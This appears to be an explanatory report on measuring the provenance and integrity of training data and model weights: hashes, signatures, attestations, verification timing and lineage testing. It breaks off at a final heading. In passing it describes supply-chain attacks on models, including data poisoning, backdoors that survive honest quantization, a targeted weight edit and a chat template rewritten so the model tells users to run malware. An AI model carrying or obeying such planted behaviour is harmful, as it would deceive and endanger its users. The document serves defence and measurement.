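# Measuring the provenance and integrity of training data and model weights

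## What do provenance and integrity mean for data and model weights?

Provenance is the record of where an asset came from, who handled it and how they made or changed it. An asset has integrity if it has not been altered since a stated reference point. Security engineers use both terms for software and hardware, and more recently for the training corpus and weights of a machine learning model. The training corpus is the collection of text, images or other data on which developers train the model. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code, so a person who receives a file of weights has to rely on records and checks.

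In guidance on cyber resiliency (a system's ability to keep working under attack and to recover afterwards), organizations measure provenance and integrity by counting the assets whose origin they know, counting those they have checked for tampering, and timing the checks. The same measures might also suit AI, because its supply chain looks like that of other software. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) compares the two part by part. Training data correspond roughly to some of the outside components on which a program depends, training code to the program's source code, the training run to the build (the process that turns source code into a finished program), and the trained model to the finished program.

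### From web page to running service

Suppose a developer wants to train a language model and publish it for anyone to download. The training data comes from web pages, and a page's owner, or a stranger who takes over its address, can rewrite it at any time. Some published datasets consist of links to pages rather than copies of them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites earlier work by Carlini and colleagues on how an adversary who obtains an expired domain name can put any content behind such a link. Someone who downloads the data later will notice the change only if the dataset's compilers recorded a fingerprint of the original content.

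The developer then filters the pages, removes duplicates and joins what is left into a corpus. Anyone with write access to the storage can then add, drop or relabel documents. Large organizations treat their training data as highly sensitive, so usually only the developer's staff could notice such changes, and they may well miss them. Data poisoning means placing material in a corpus to change how the trained model behaves. It can be hard to detect in large and complex datasets, especially when the data is already compromised at its source, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (March 2026), joint guidance from cyber-security agencies in eight countries. A dataset can also carry an attack on the machine that reads it. In July 2026, intruders got into Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets, with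 a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the site's data-processing software, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

A model's weights depend on the training corpus, but also on the training code, frameworks such as PyTorch and the libraries beneath them. Cesarano (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured 48 production-quality open-source projects. Together they depend on 11,508 packages, and the total is roughly 392 million lines of code. An attacker who alters one of those packages may be able to change the weights, and so may an employee with access to the run. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that ByteDance reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with training. The engineers in charge can trace such interference if they have logged the exact code, data and settings, but an outsider can see only the final weights.

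During and after the training run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. A checkpoint is an ordinary file, so an intruder can overwrite some of its numbers or swap it for another file. Some formats, such as Python's pickle, can also hold code that runs when someone loads the file. The developer can detect any of these changes if someone took a fingerprint of the file when it was new.

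The developer then uploads the model to a public repository, where the repository's operator could alter it, as could anyone who obtains the developer's login. Researchers once found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, and some account holders there can write to hundreds of models. An attacker may instead publish an imitation of the real model. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model nearly word for word and delivered data-stealing software to Windows users. It reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), though the attackers probably inflated the count. OpenAI could have noticed the imitation, and so could any user who looked closely at the account name.

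People who run models on their own computers typically run a quantized copy of the developer's file, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Sometimes the person who made the copy has also fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on new data. Either operation changes the weights, so a fingerprint of the original file cannot match the copy even when everyone acted honestly. The maker of the copy is usually a third party, as Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, and can slip in other changes. Another user could detect these by repeating the conversion and comparing the results.

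Finally, an operator loads the file into graphics processors and answers requests. Gan and Ghodsi note that an attacker can tamper with a file on the user's own storage after a clean download, so they argue that systems should check the file every time they load it. A customer who uses the model over the internet can verify less than anyone earlier in the chain, because the customer sees only the answers. The operator could substitute a different model, a more coarsely quantized copy or new hidden instructions.

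### Four claims about a file

A label such as "verified model" can mean four different things: that nobody has changed the file since some reference point, that it comes from the party named as its source, that its makers produced it in the stated way from the stated inputs, or that it is fit to use. Practitioners do not always distinguish between these claims. In *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a record of an industry meeting on software supply chains, one participant combined the first two, describing it as an open problem to confirm that a downloaded model comes from its claimed author and is free of tampering. Another participant asked for something different, the tracking of a model's origin, development history and dependencies.

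The claim that a file is unchanged rests on a cryptographic hash, the "fingerprint" of the preceding paragraphs. A hash is a short value computed from the file, and finding a different file with the same value is infeasible. The common algorithm SHA-256 turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a 64-character value that begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence produces a very different value, which begins ef537f25. No one can tell from the new value how small the edit was. Similarly, changing one weight among billions in a model changes the hash of its file.

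A matching hash shows only that a file is the same as the reference file. If someone poisoned a dataset before its publisher computed the hash, the poisoned version will match. NCSC New Zealand describes this limit for both checksums and signatures. What a hash can detect also depends on which bytes it covers. A Russian news report, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), describes five malicious repositories that the security specialist Düzgün found among 3.27 million on Hugging Face. In the campaign that Düzgün studied most closely, the attackers had appended a Windows program to the end of a model file, after the region that holds the weights. They had also rewritten the chat template, the text that determines how each request reaches the model, so that every answer opened with a command to unpack and run the program. The model otherwise behaved normally. If the attackers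 left the weights unchanged, as that behavior suggests, a hash of the weights alone would have matched the original. A hash of the whole file would have differed from the original's, but it would have matched any hash that the attackers published with their own upload.

A publisher adds a digital signature to a file to show that it comes from the named party. The publisher computes the signature from the file's hash with a private key, and anyone who has the corresponding public key can check that the key's holder approved exactly this file. Users also need a way to connect the key with a name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, issues a certificate that ties the key to an account the signer has just logged in to, such as a Google or Microsoft account. The certificate typically expires within minutes. A user who required a signature in OpenAI's name would have rejected the fake Privacy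 Filter, even if it came with correct hashes.

A thief who takes over the account can sign just as well as its owner. Sigstore therefore also enters each signature in a transparency log, a public, append-only record in which others can detect any later removal or change. The idea comes from the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. After the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued such certificates, engineers set up public logs of certificates so that website operators could spot any they had never requested. A log does not prevent the theft, and an entry in it does not show that a model is good. Publishers also have to check the log to notice signatures they did not make.

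An attestation is a signed statement about an asset. It can record what a hash and a name cannot, such as which process produced the asset from which inputs. In the in-toto format, which many software projects use, the statement contains the hashes of one or more files, the type of statement, and the claims about those files. For a model, the claims might be that a certain training program read the corpus with one hash and wrote the checkpoint with another. *Atlas* (2025) proposes keeping a signed record of each transformation of a dataset or model in a transparency log, so that the records form a chain through the model's whole history.

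The chain is only as reliable as the people who sign it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software vendor JFrog, explain in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature shows who signed a statement and that nobody has edited it since, but not that its claims are true or that the signer included every relevant fact. Where feasible, an independent party can get better evidence by repeating the step and producing the same file.

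Only tests of a model's behavior directly measure whether it is fit for use. NCSC New Zealand accordingly lists performance testing as a separate measure from hashes and signatures.

The threat analysis by Liu and Tsai describes a case in which only fitness fails. A developer plants a backdoor (hidden behavior that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present) in the full-precision weights and signs them. A second party quantizes those weights honestly, publishes the exact recipe and software settings, and signs the result. A careful user checks both signatures, repeats the conversion, and gets a bit-identical file. Nobody has altered the file, it comes from the named parties, and they made it as they said. The file still contains the backdoor, because the honest conversion started from malicious weights. Even a truthful attestation of the training run would not have helped by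 itself, since it could list, by hash, the corpus that contained the poisoned documents.

### The parts of a metric

A coverage metric is the share of a defined set of assets on which someone can perform, or has performed, a stated check. Time-to-validate is the time from a stated start, such as the receipt of an asset or an alert, to the completion of a check. To define either metric, an analyst must specify what counts as a success (the numerator of a coverage metric), which assets belong to the set (the denominator), when timing starts and stops or the date of the count, and what evidence is sufficient.

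Liu and Tsai set all of this out in unusual detail. They wanted to know for what share of popular quantized models an outsider could repeat the quantization and obtain an identical file. Their denominator began with the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face, as of August 2026, that offer models in GGUF, a file format for running language models locally. Two had no usable weight file, which left 198, from 61 publishers, and the authors scored one representative file from each. They froze the list so that others can repeat the count, with the warning that repositories change and a later run may differ. As evidence they required a public record of every input, including the compiler and processor settings behind the program that did the quantizing, because small differences in rounding can change the stored numbers. Not one repository passed. With weaker evidence the same 198 repositories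 score quite differently:

| Evidence accepted | Repositories that pass |
|---|---|
| An outsider can obtain the source weights and any calibration data | 148 of 198 |
| The model's description states which release of the quantizing program its maker used | 19 of 198 |
| A public record covers every input, including the build settings | 0 of 198 |

The zero is partly due to the GGUF format, which has no field for the build settings, so part of the test was bound to fail whatever the publishers did. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two details missing from the descriptions and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, and five of eight on Arm processors. "No popular quantized model is verifiable" would therefore be a poor summary of these results.

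The choice of denominator can make signature coverage misleading. Suppose a corpus combines ten datasets. Nine are small and signed by their publishers, while the tenth is unsigned and holds 95 percent of the text. Signature coverage is 90 percent by number of datasets but 5 percent by amount of text. A denominator limited to data and weights also leaves out the thousands of software packages used in the training run.

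The fake Privacy Filter was downloaded a reported 244,000 times within 18 hours of appearing. A ten-minute scan that began the next day would have come too late for those users, but it would still look fast if timed from the start of the scan. A coverage figure can also become outdated, because a file that passed a check at download may have changed by the time a server loads it.

Evidence is perhaps the easiest part to leave vague. Days after detecting the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face announced that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, and in the same sentence that its own container images and published packages were "verified clean". "Verified clean" implies a completed check, but "no evidence of tampering" could describe either a thorough comparison of every file or a brief search that found nothing. An analyst who accepted both phrases as proof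 of checking would report full coverage of the site's public models, while one who required a completed comparison for each file would have no figure to report.

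## How are model weights checked for alteration, and how fast?

Checking whether a model has changed since its release requires a trustworthy record of the original files. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for such records. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed the format with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the first stable version of the model-signing software in April 2025.

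### Signing a model and checking the signature

A published model is usually a folder containing the weights, often split over several files, along with configuration files and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model reads. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest as a whole. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, the manifest and signature sit in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to change or repackage the model.

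Publishers can sign a model through Sigstore. The program that trains the model logs in under a developer's identity or its own and signs with a short-lived certificate. The publisher uploads the signature and certificate with the model, along with proof that they are in Sigstore's transparency log, so that users can still check the signature after the certificate expires. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this as the default for every training pipeline. Publishers who prefer to manage their own keys can use a company certificate, a self-signed certificate or a plain key pair.

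To check a model, the user's software verifies the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of every file and compares the hashes with those listed in the manifest. If an attacker changes one weight, the hash of that file no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also corrects the manifest, the publisher's signature is no longer valid. If the attacker then signs the new manifest with another key, the hashes match and the signature is valid, even though it came from the attacker and not the publisher.

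The user can detect this last trick only if they know whose signature to expect, so the OMS software requires that information. With Sigstore, the user supplies the signer's identity and the login service that verifies it; with certificates, a root certificate they already trust; and with a plain key pair, the publisher's public key. The user has to get this information from somewhere other than the download page. If the fake Privacy Filter had been signed, a user who copied the expected identity from its description would only have confirmed that the attackers signed their own upload.

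*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) tests eight manipulations of this kind on a small Python library of the same name, which stores a manifest beside each saved model. Without a key, the library accepted a substitute file that came with a matching manifest. When Dhekne required a key, the library rejected an unsigned substitute and one signed with the wrong key. However, the sender and recipient share the same secret, so anyone who can check a model can also forge one. Dhekne predicted that such a forgery would pass, and it did. OMS uses public-key signatures, which recipients can check but not produce.

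The argument for applying this software method to models is that both face similar attacks. In their conference slides, Meiklejohn and colleagues mark eight points of attack on a diagram of the open-source software supply chain, including the dependencies, the build process and the package registry, and mark the same eight on a diagram for open models. They add that attackers have already exploited some of the weaknesses in the model supply chain. Many people who download open models also lack the expertise or computing power to build their own.

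A signature addresses only part of the problem that Meiklejohn and colleagues describe. It exposes malware substituted for a signed model, but not a vulnerable framework or poisoned or restricted data, which affect the model before anyone signs it. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore treat proof about the training data as a separate task, and propose using Sigstore for that too. Maruseac and colleagues also call model signing "just the first step", with dataset signatures to follow. OpenSSF is working with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, to add details such as the sources of the training data and the hardware used. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents signing as a step towards tamper-proof records of such details.

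A signature can reveal only changes made after signing, so it helps to sign early. If the training program signs the weights as soon as it saves them, the signature can reveal any change made before they reach the user. Sigstore's developers also suggest that model repositories could sign any unsigned model during upload. This would raise the share of signed models, but the repository's signature could not reveal changes made between training and upload.

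### How long does hashing take?

A computer has to read all of a file to hash it, so larger models take longer. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. At an assumed speed of 2 GB per second, hashing it takes 70 seconds.

Several measured speeds are lower. Dhekne timed Modelstamp on files of 10 MiB, 100 MiB and 1 GiB. The largest took 3.334 seconds, or about 0.32 GB per second, even though the file was already in memory. Gan and Ghodsi, whose system Sentry checks models on graphics processors, report that an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, depending on the algorithm. GPT2-XL has 1.6 billion weights and took up about 8.6 GB in their tests.

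Disk speed can matter more than processor speed when hashing model weights. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, studied how models reach the machines that run them under Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many computers. The test machine was a rented cloud server with eight virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and a disk that handled 125 MiB per second. After a 14 GB download, a separate hashing pass took about 13 seconds because the file was still in memory. A 140 GB file did not fit in memory, so the machine read it back from the disk, and the pass took almost 20 minutes.

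| Measurement | Speed | Time for 140 GB at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed speed | 2 GB/s | 70 seconds |
| Kliukovkin, 14 GB file still in memory | 1.05 GB/s | about 2 minutes |
| Gan and Ghodsi, slowest algorithm on an ordinary processor | 0.33 GB/s | about 7 minutes |
| Dhekne, 1 GiB file in memory | 0.32 GB/s | about 7 minutes |
| Kliukovkin, 140 GB file on disk | 0.12 GB/s | about 20 minutes |

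The machines and algorithms differ, so the table does not rank the systems. Only the last row comes from a full-size test.

Graphics processors can hash much faster if they can work on many parts of a model at once. An ordinary hash function has to go through a file in order, because each step needs the result of the previous one. Sentry instead uses a Merkle tree. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks independently, and hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains.

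In an October 2025 paper, Gan and Ghodsi compared an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card with a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO processor running hashlib, Python's standard hashing library. The tree version that was usually fastest ran 11 to 269 times as fast as the processor, with the largest speedup for GPT2-XL hashed with SHA3. With SHA-256, the same card was at most 30 times as fast, because modern processors have special instructions for that algorithm. An A100, a data-center graphics card, was up to 52 times as fast.

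Some of this gain probably comes from the tree rather than the graphics card. The baseline hashed each model sequentially, which would leave most of a 64-core processor idle, whereas with a tree the cores could have hashed blocks in parallel. A tree also produces a different value from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same data, so users can check a model this way only if the publisher signed the tree's value. The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, and a 140 GB model would not fit in the A6000's 48 GB of memory.

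Spoczynski and Melara made a similar proposal for Intel's graphics processors, also in October 2025, in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They estimate that an ordinary processor needs several minutes to check 100 GB with SHA-256, and claim that their method cuts this to seconds. Elsewhere they estimate that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take an ordinary processor 50 to 100 hours. That is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, or 36 to 72 seconds for 100 GB, so the gain would be considerably smaller by this second estimate.

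The paper also claims that checking takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. Only weights already in the graphics processor's memory could be checked that quickly. By the paper's figures, the connection from main memory to the graphics processor carries 32 GB per second, so for a 140 GB model the transfer alone takes more than four seconds.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The time-to-validate for a single file depends on which steps the clock includes. Kliukovkin's tests with 140 GB give these results:

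| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Download begins | Download ends, with no check | 2,220 seconds (37 minutes) |
| Download begins | Hash computed during the download is ready | 2,220 seconds (37 minutes) |
| Download begins | Hash computed after the download is ready | 3,407 seconds (57 minutes) |
| Download ends | Hash computed after the download is ready | 1,186 seconds (20 minutes) |

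Hashing the data during the download changed the total time by less than 0.1 percent, because the processor worked faster than the disk and the network. Hashing it afterwards added 53.4 percent. An organization that hashes afterwards could truthfully report 20 minutes for the hashing alone, or 57 minutes including the download. One that hashes during the download could report 37 minutes for the whole process, or almost nothing if it starts timing when the download ends.

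Checking the signature itself takes little computation because it involves only the short manifest, not the weights. Gan and Ghodsi needed about 9 milliseconds to sign a model's hash on the graphics card, and 128 milliseconds to verify the signatures of 128 data providers together. Kliukovkin did not time this step but notes that checks through Sigstore may also have to wait for network replies. Machines without an internet connection cannot reach the public service, so their operators must use keys or certificates they installed beforehand.

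Kliukovkin measured the whole wait for a model, from starting the server to its first answer. When the server downloaded the model from ordinary cloud-style storage, the wait was 39.6 seconds for 2 GB, 137.8 seconds for 14 GB and about 39 minutes for 140 GB. Kliukovkin also tested models packaged as container images, the format in which Kubernetes normally receives programs. The first start with a 140 GB image took about 76 minutes, because the system wrote the data to disk and then unpacked it in a second pass. Later starts on the same machine took under 12 seconds at every size, because the machine had kept a copy. With ordinary storage, the server needed to download all 140 GB again, which took about 41 minutes.

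These figures exclude loading the weights into a graphics processor. Kliukovkin's test files were random data around a tiny real model, and the storage was on the same machine as the server, so a real service would probably take longer to start.

Hashing 140 GB would take 70 seconds even at 2 GB per second, so a start of under 12 seconds on such a machine cannot include a fresh hash. It relies on whatever check took place when the copy first arrived, perhaps weeks before. If an operator logs each of these starts as a validation that took no time, the average time-to-validate will fall with every restart, even though no one has checked the weights again.

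After an alert, an operator may need to check every model in use. Checking the 10,000 models in Spoczynski and Melara's example would take 50 to 100 hours of computation, or 2.5 to 5 hours if the operator could divide the work evenly among 20 machines and the storage could supply all of them at full speed. Readers can estimate the total time only if the operator reports the number of models and how many checks can run at once, as well as the time for one model.

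### Changes after the check

Someone can still change a file after it passes a check. Security engineers call the interval before its use a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

Many operators configure Kubernetes to check the signatures of container images before it allows a program to start, but a model in ordinary storage is downloaded after that check. At the time of the check, Kubernetes has only the model's address, and an attacker who controls the storage can change the model stored there. Kliukovkin, who contributes to the model-serving software KServe, has therefore proposed that the component that downloads the model should also verify it. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal when the study appeared in July 2026.

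A malicious program could alter model files after they are verified during download, because several programs may share the disk area that holds them. If the model server crashes and restarts, the download component does not run again, so the server reads the files without a new check. Kliukovkin's design reduces the risk by giving the server read-only access, but it relies on the operator to keep malicious programs away.

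An attacker with access to the graphics memory, or to the connection between the main processor and the graphics processor, can change weights after the main processor has checked them. To protect this last step, Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing the weights on the graphics processor itself, inside a trusted execution environment, which is a hardware-protected area that can attest to which code it runs. They say the full protection depends on future Intel hardware that extends this area to graphics processors.

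The example code for PyTorch also has a gap. It reads the model file and hashes its contents on the graphics processor, then opens the file again by name to load the model. An attacker who swapped the file between the two readings would escape the check. Loading the model from the bytes already hashed would avoid this.

An operator can also repeat the check while the model runs. One of Spoczynski and Melara's examples rechecks a model every 30 seconds. The model's name suggests that it has 7 billion weights. At 2 bytes per weight and a hashing speed of 2 GB per second, each check would take 7 seconds. A model with 70 billion weights would take 70 seconds, so checking it every 30 seconds would require faster hashing. An altered model could still answer requests until the next check finishes.

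An attacker can also pass the check by replacing the model with an older version and its original signature, which is still valid. If the publisher released the new version to fix a flaw, users will get the flaw back. Dhekne tried this with Modelstamp, and the old model and signature passed. Kliukovkin describes the same weakness in OMS signatures, and adds that an attacker could substitute a different model from the same publisher. To prevent either substitution, the operator can check for the expected name and version as well as the signer, or for the exact hash of the manifest. The exact hash is stricter, but the operator has to update it with every release.

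The consequences of a failed check vary too. Kliukovkin's proposal has a strict mode, in which the server does not start if the check fails, the signature is missing or the checking software crashes. Missing signatures have to count as failures because an attacker who controls the storage can delete them. However, such an attacker can also keep the service from starting. In the other mode, the operator receives a warning and the server starts anyway. Kliukovkin intends this mode only for a transition period and says that it does not protect the model. Operators using either mode could report that they check 100 percent of their models, so a coverage figure is more informative if they also report what happens after a failure.

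### Checking before opening

Pickle files and some other formats can run code as they load, so checking the weights after loading is too late. By then, an attacker's code may already have stolen data or installed other software.

Modelstamp therefore finishes its checks before letting Python open the file. It first reads the manifest and, if the user has supplied a key, confirms that the manifest is genuine. It then compares the file's size, which takes almost no time, and then its hash. If either differs, the library does not load the model. Dhekne stresses that a pickle file that passes can still be harmful if it was malicious when its owner first saved it.

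Sentry works in the opposite order, hashing the weights after they are loaded into the graphics processor's memory. PyTorch has to open the file to load them, and if the file is in pickle format, any harmful code in it will run before Sentry checks the weights. Sentry users would also need to check the file before opening it, or use a format that holds only numbers.

### Files and software outside the signature

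Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) point out in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that a signature on the weights alone cannot reveal changes to templates and configuration files. Signing and checking the whole bundle closes this gap. An OMS manifest can list all of these files if the publisher includes them. Sentry's hash of a model covers only the weights in memory, so a user would have to check the other files separately.

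A coverage metric measured in bytes can hide this omission. If a publisher signs 140 GB of weights but leaves out a 10 KB chat template, the signature covers more than 99.9999 percent of the data but would not detect a rewritten template like the one Düzgün found. Counting files, or stating which kinds of file the manifest must include, would show the missing signature more clearly.

The signature usually does not cover the software that loads the model either. An update can change the libraries a model uses without changing the saved model, and Dhekne designed Modelstamp partly to detect this. When someone saves a model, Modelstamp records the installed versions of nine common Python packages. Before loading the model, it compares the relevant ones with the versions installed at that time. In 14 tests, it reported every change to a relevant package, such as an update of scikit-learn from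 version 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, and ignored updates to unrelated ones. Dhekne chose the tests to confirm that Modelstamp follows its own rules, so they do not show how often it would catch such changes in practice. It also does not record graphics driver versions, which can affect a model's output. Many updates leave a model's answers unchanged, so a different version is only a reason to test the model again. By default, Modelstamp warns the user about the difference and then loads the model.

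## Can a model be traced after it has been modified?

A publisher's signature covers only the exact files the publisher released, so it does not apply to the quantized or fine-tuned copies that many people run. To trace such a copy to the original model, a user needs either a reliable record of how it was modified or a way to identify the original from the copy itself.

### Why each modification gives a new hash

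Suppose a model contains the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.68 and −0.44, stored with 16 bits each. A quantizing program can replace them with a shared scale of 0.1 and the whole numbers 3, −1, 7 and −4, which need only 4 bits each. When the model runs, the computer multiplies each whole number by the scale to get 0.3, −0.1, 0.7 and −0.4. The model behaves almost as before, but the stored bytes are different, so the hash is different too. Rounding also discards digits, so nobody can recover the original weights from the smaller file and hash those instead.

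Fine-tuning changes the weights, usually by small amounts. Merging combines several models, for example by averaging their corresponding weights. Even changing the file format alters the hash. In *modelDNA* (2026), Bin Adil and Aamir note that the usual converter to GGUF reorders some rows of weights in Llama-type models, so the same numbers end up in different places.

The person who makes the new file can sign it, but as Liu and Tsai point out, that signature does not show that the file is a faithful conversion of the original. A dishonest converter could add a backdoor and still sign the result.

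### Repeating a quantization

A verifier can test a quantized file by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. None of the 198 popular repositories in Liu and Tsai's count had a complete public record of the inputs, but they still tried to reproduce an 8-bit file and a file of roughly 4 bits per weight from each of four repositories. These four come from a publisher who discloses more than most, and they hold versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and of three smaller Qwen3.5 models. Each offers the full-precision weights and a calibration file, and names the release of llama.cpp, the open-source program that quantized the weights. The calibration file records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text, so that the program can round the important ones more carefully.

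One of the eight files was reproduced from the models' descriptions alone. The descriptions left out the precision of each part of the model and a compiler setting.

A file labeled "4-bit" can contain a mixture of precisions. In the Qwen3.5 models, the publisher had kept some parts at 32 bits and stored others at 5, 6 or 8. The file's header lists these choices, so a verifier can copy them. Liu and Tsai reproduced none of the 23 available quantized versions of the smallest model from the label alone, but reproduced all of them with the choices copied from the header.

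The compiler setting affects how a processor computes a × b + c. The processor can round after both the multiplication and the addition, or only once at the end, and this choice can change the last digit of the result. That small difference can change which scale llama.cpp selects for a block of weights when two scales are almost equally good. In the example above, a scale of 0.097 would change the last whole number from −4 to −5. In recent releases, llama.cpp rounds once by default on Arm processors and twice on x86.

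With both details supplied, only one of the eight files failed to match on x86, and three failed on Arm. Two of the Arm failures were harmless because the files stored the same zeros under different codes. The 4-bit file of the 7-billion-weight model failed on both processors. Its publisher had made it with an older release, which adapts to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and setting but found no match.

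They also isolated the effect of the compiler setting. Using one release of llama.cpp, they quantized a model with 1.5 billion weights into four formats on an Apple computer with an Arm processor and on an x86 computer running Linux. Ten repetitions on the same machine always gave the same file, but the files for three of the four formats differed between the two machines. When they switched off the single rounding on both machines, all four matched. The model was then 0.06 percent worse at predicting text, which is within the measurement error, but they checked only one model in one format.

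The calibration file was harder to recreate. Liu and Tsai had the same sample text and release of llama.cpp, yet none of the file's 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005 percent, but quantizing with the recreated file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (arrays of weights). Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself, along with its hash.

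A verifier who accepts a near match could miss tampering. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, harmless differences between builds affected about 0.22 percent of the weights in the 4-bit format. Liu and Tsai estimate that a verifier who tolerated all the variation they measured between builds could overlook about two million small random changes to that model. A deliberate attacker needs far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the row of weights for the word "hot" so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Their statistical checks did not detect the change, but requiring an exact match would have exposed it.

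### The comparison with software

Software engineers addressed a similar problem with compiled programs through reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the same source code and get an identical program. When testers built the packages in one release of the Linux distribution Debian twice, in deliberately different environments, about 96.9 percent came out identical.

Many differences between software builds come from dates, folder names or the order of files, which engineers can standardize without affecting the program. In quantized models, the differences are in the weights themselves, so a converter has to use settings that give the same weights on every machine, or record its settings so that others can copy them. Debian already keeps such records for its packages.

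The technical difference is smaller than the gap between 96.9 percent and 0 of 198 suggests. Debian's testers control the inputs and check whether the results match, whereas Liu and Tsai counted whether publishers disclosed the inputs. A figure comparable with Debian's would require repeating the conversion for every repository that offers its source weights. So far, the trial shows only that a verifier could reproduce at least three of the 198 files by guessing the settings.

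### Signed records of a conversion

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of everything that went into it. The manifest would contain hashes of the source weights and the calibration file, the precision of each tensor, the release and build settings of the quantizing program, and the other parts of the model, such as the chat template. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log. Users could look up the results without repeating the conversion themselves, and one honest rebuilder would be enough to expose a false claim. Liu and Tsai also recommend that llama.cpp switch off the single rounding by default. A contributor proposed this in July 2026, but the project had not adopted it by September.

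Rebuilders would save little by checking only a sample of blocks. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker altered 100 of them, a rebuilder would have to check about 800,000 random blocks for a 95 percent chance of finding one. The rebuilder would still have to download the original model (about 14 GB) to confirm its hash.

A signed record can be useful even if nobody repeats the conversion, provided that the user trusts the person who signed it. It names the parent and the child by their hashes, and a series of such records can link a quantized file to a fine-tuned model and then to the original. This is probably the more practical course for fine-tuning, which takes much more computation to repeat than quantization. (Proofs about the training run itself raise further problems.)

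The formats for such records exist, but they do not yet require enough detail for others to repeat a quantization. In-toto statements and those of SLSA, an industry framework for recording how software was built, can hold any of the necessary facts. None of the specifications Liu and Tsai examined requires the calibration file as an input, or build settings in a form that others could recreate. An August 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, includes a hash of the quantizing program and a permitted error for each layer. Others could use the hash to identify the program, but not to build an equivalent one for another processor. A small targeted change like the one to "hot" could also stay within the permitted error.

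Some quantization methods run on graphics processors and may not give identical files. For these, Liu and Tsai suggest a trusted execution environment, which could attest that an approved program ran on the stated inputs. The user would then have to trust the hardware and whoever approved the program.

Many models come with no provenance record. Hugging Face lets publishers name a base model but does not verify the claim. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier survey of the site in which more than 60 percent of models had no parent model listed, though some of those were presumably trained from scratch.

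### Recognizing a parent from its answers

If there is no record of which model another was derived from, an investigator can run a statistical lineage test, which looks for similarities that the derived model has kept from the original. The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses only the models' answers, so it also works on models available only as an online service.

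To test whether one model (the child) was made by modifying another (the parent), Nikolić and colleagues give both the same unfinished sentences and count how often they predict the same next token (a word or part of a word). Unrelated models also agree fairly often, because they learned the same language. The researchers therefore also compare the suspected child with control models, which are similar in ability to the suspected parent but are not ancestors of the child. Suppose the child agrees with the suspected parent on 52 percent of 3,000 prompts, and with the closest control model on 40 percent. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, but it could easily produce a gap of one percentage point. The test reports a match only if the gap is statistically significant for every control model, with the overall probability of an error due to chance limited to 5 percent.

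That limit accounts only for chance in the investigator's choice of prompts. Two medical models trained on similar data may really agree more with each other than with general-purpose controls, even though neither descends from the other. Using more prompts would only make the false match look more certain.

The test was tried on two collections of models from Hugging Face. Bench-A has 100 models derived from 10 pre-trained ones, with 1 to 4 billion weights each. Bench-B has 383 derived from 57, all with under 1 billion weights. Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true relationships the test finds.

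| Prompts per model | Bench-A precision | Bench-A recall | Bench-B precision | Bench-B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89 percent on Bench-A and 82 percent on Bench-B, and precision was between 90 and 95 percent. Precision fell as the number of prompts grew because the test began to pick up weaker similarities between unrelated models.

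The choice of control models mattered even more. With only four random controls, precision was 55 percent on Bench-A and below 10 percent on Bench-B, which includes many specialized models. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody will try to evade the test. A developer who knew how it worked could alter the model's answers to hide the resemblance.

### Recognizing a parent from its weights

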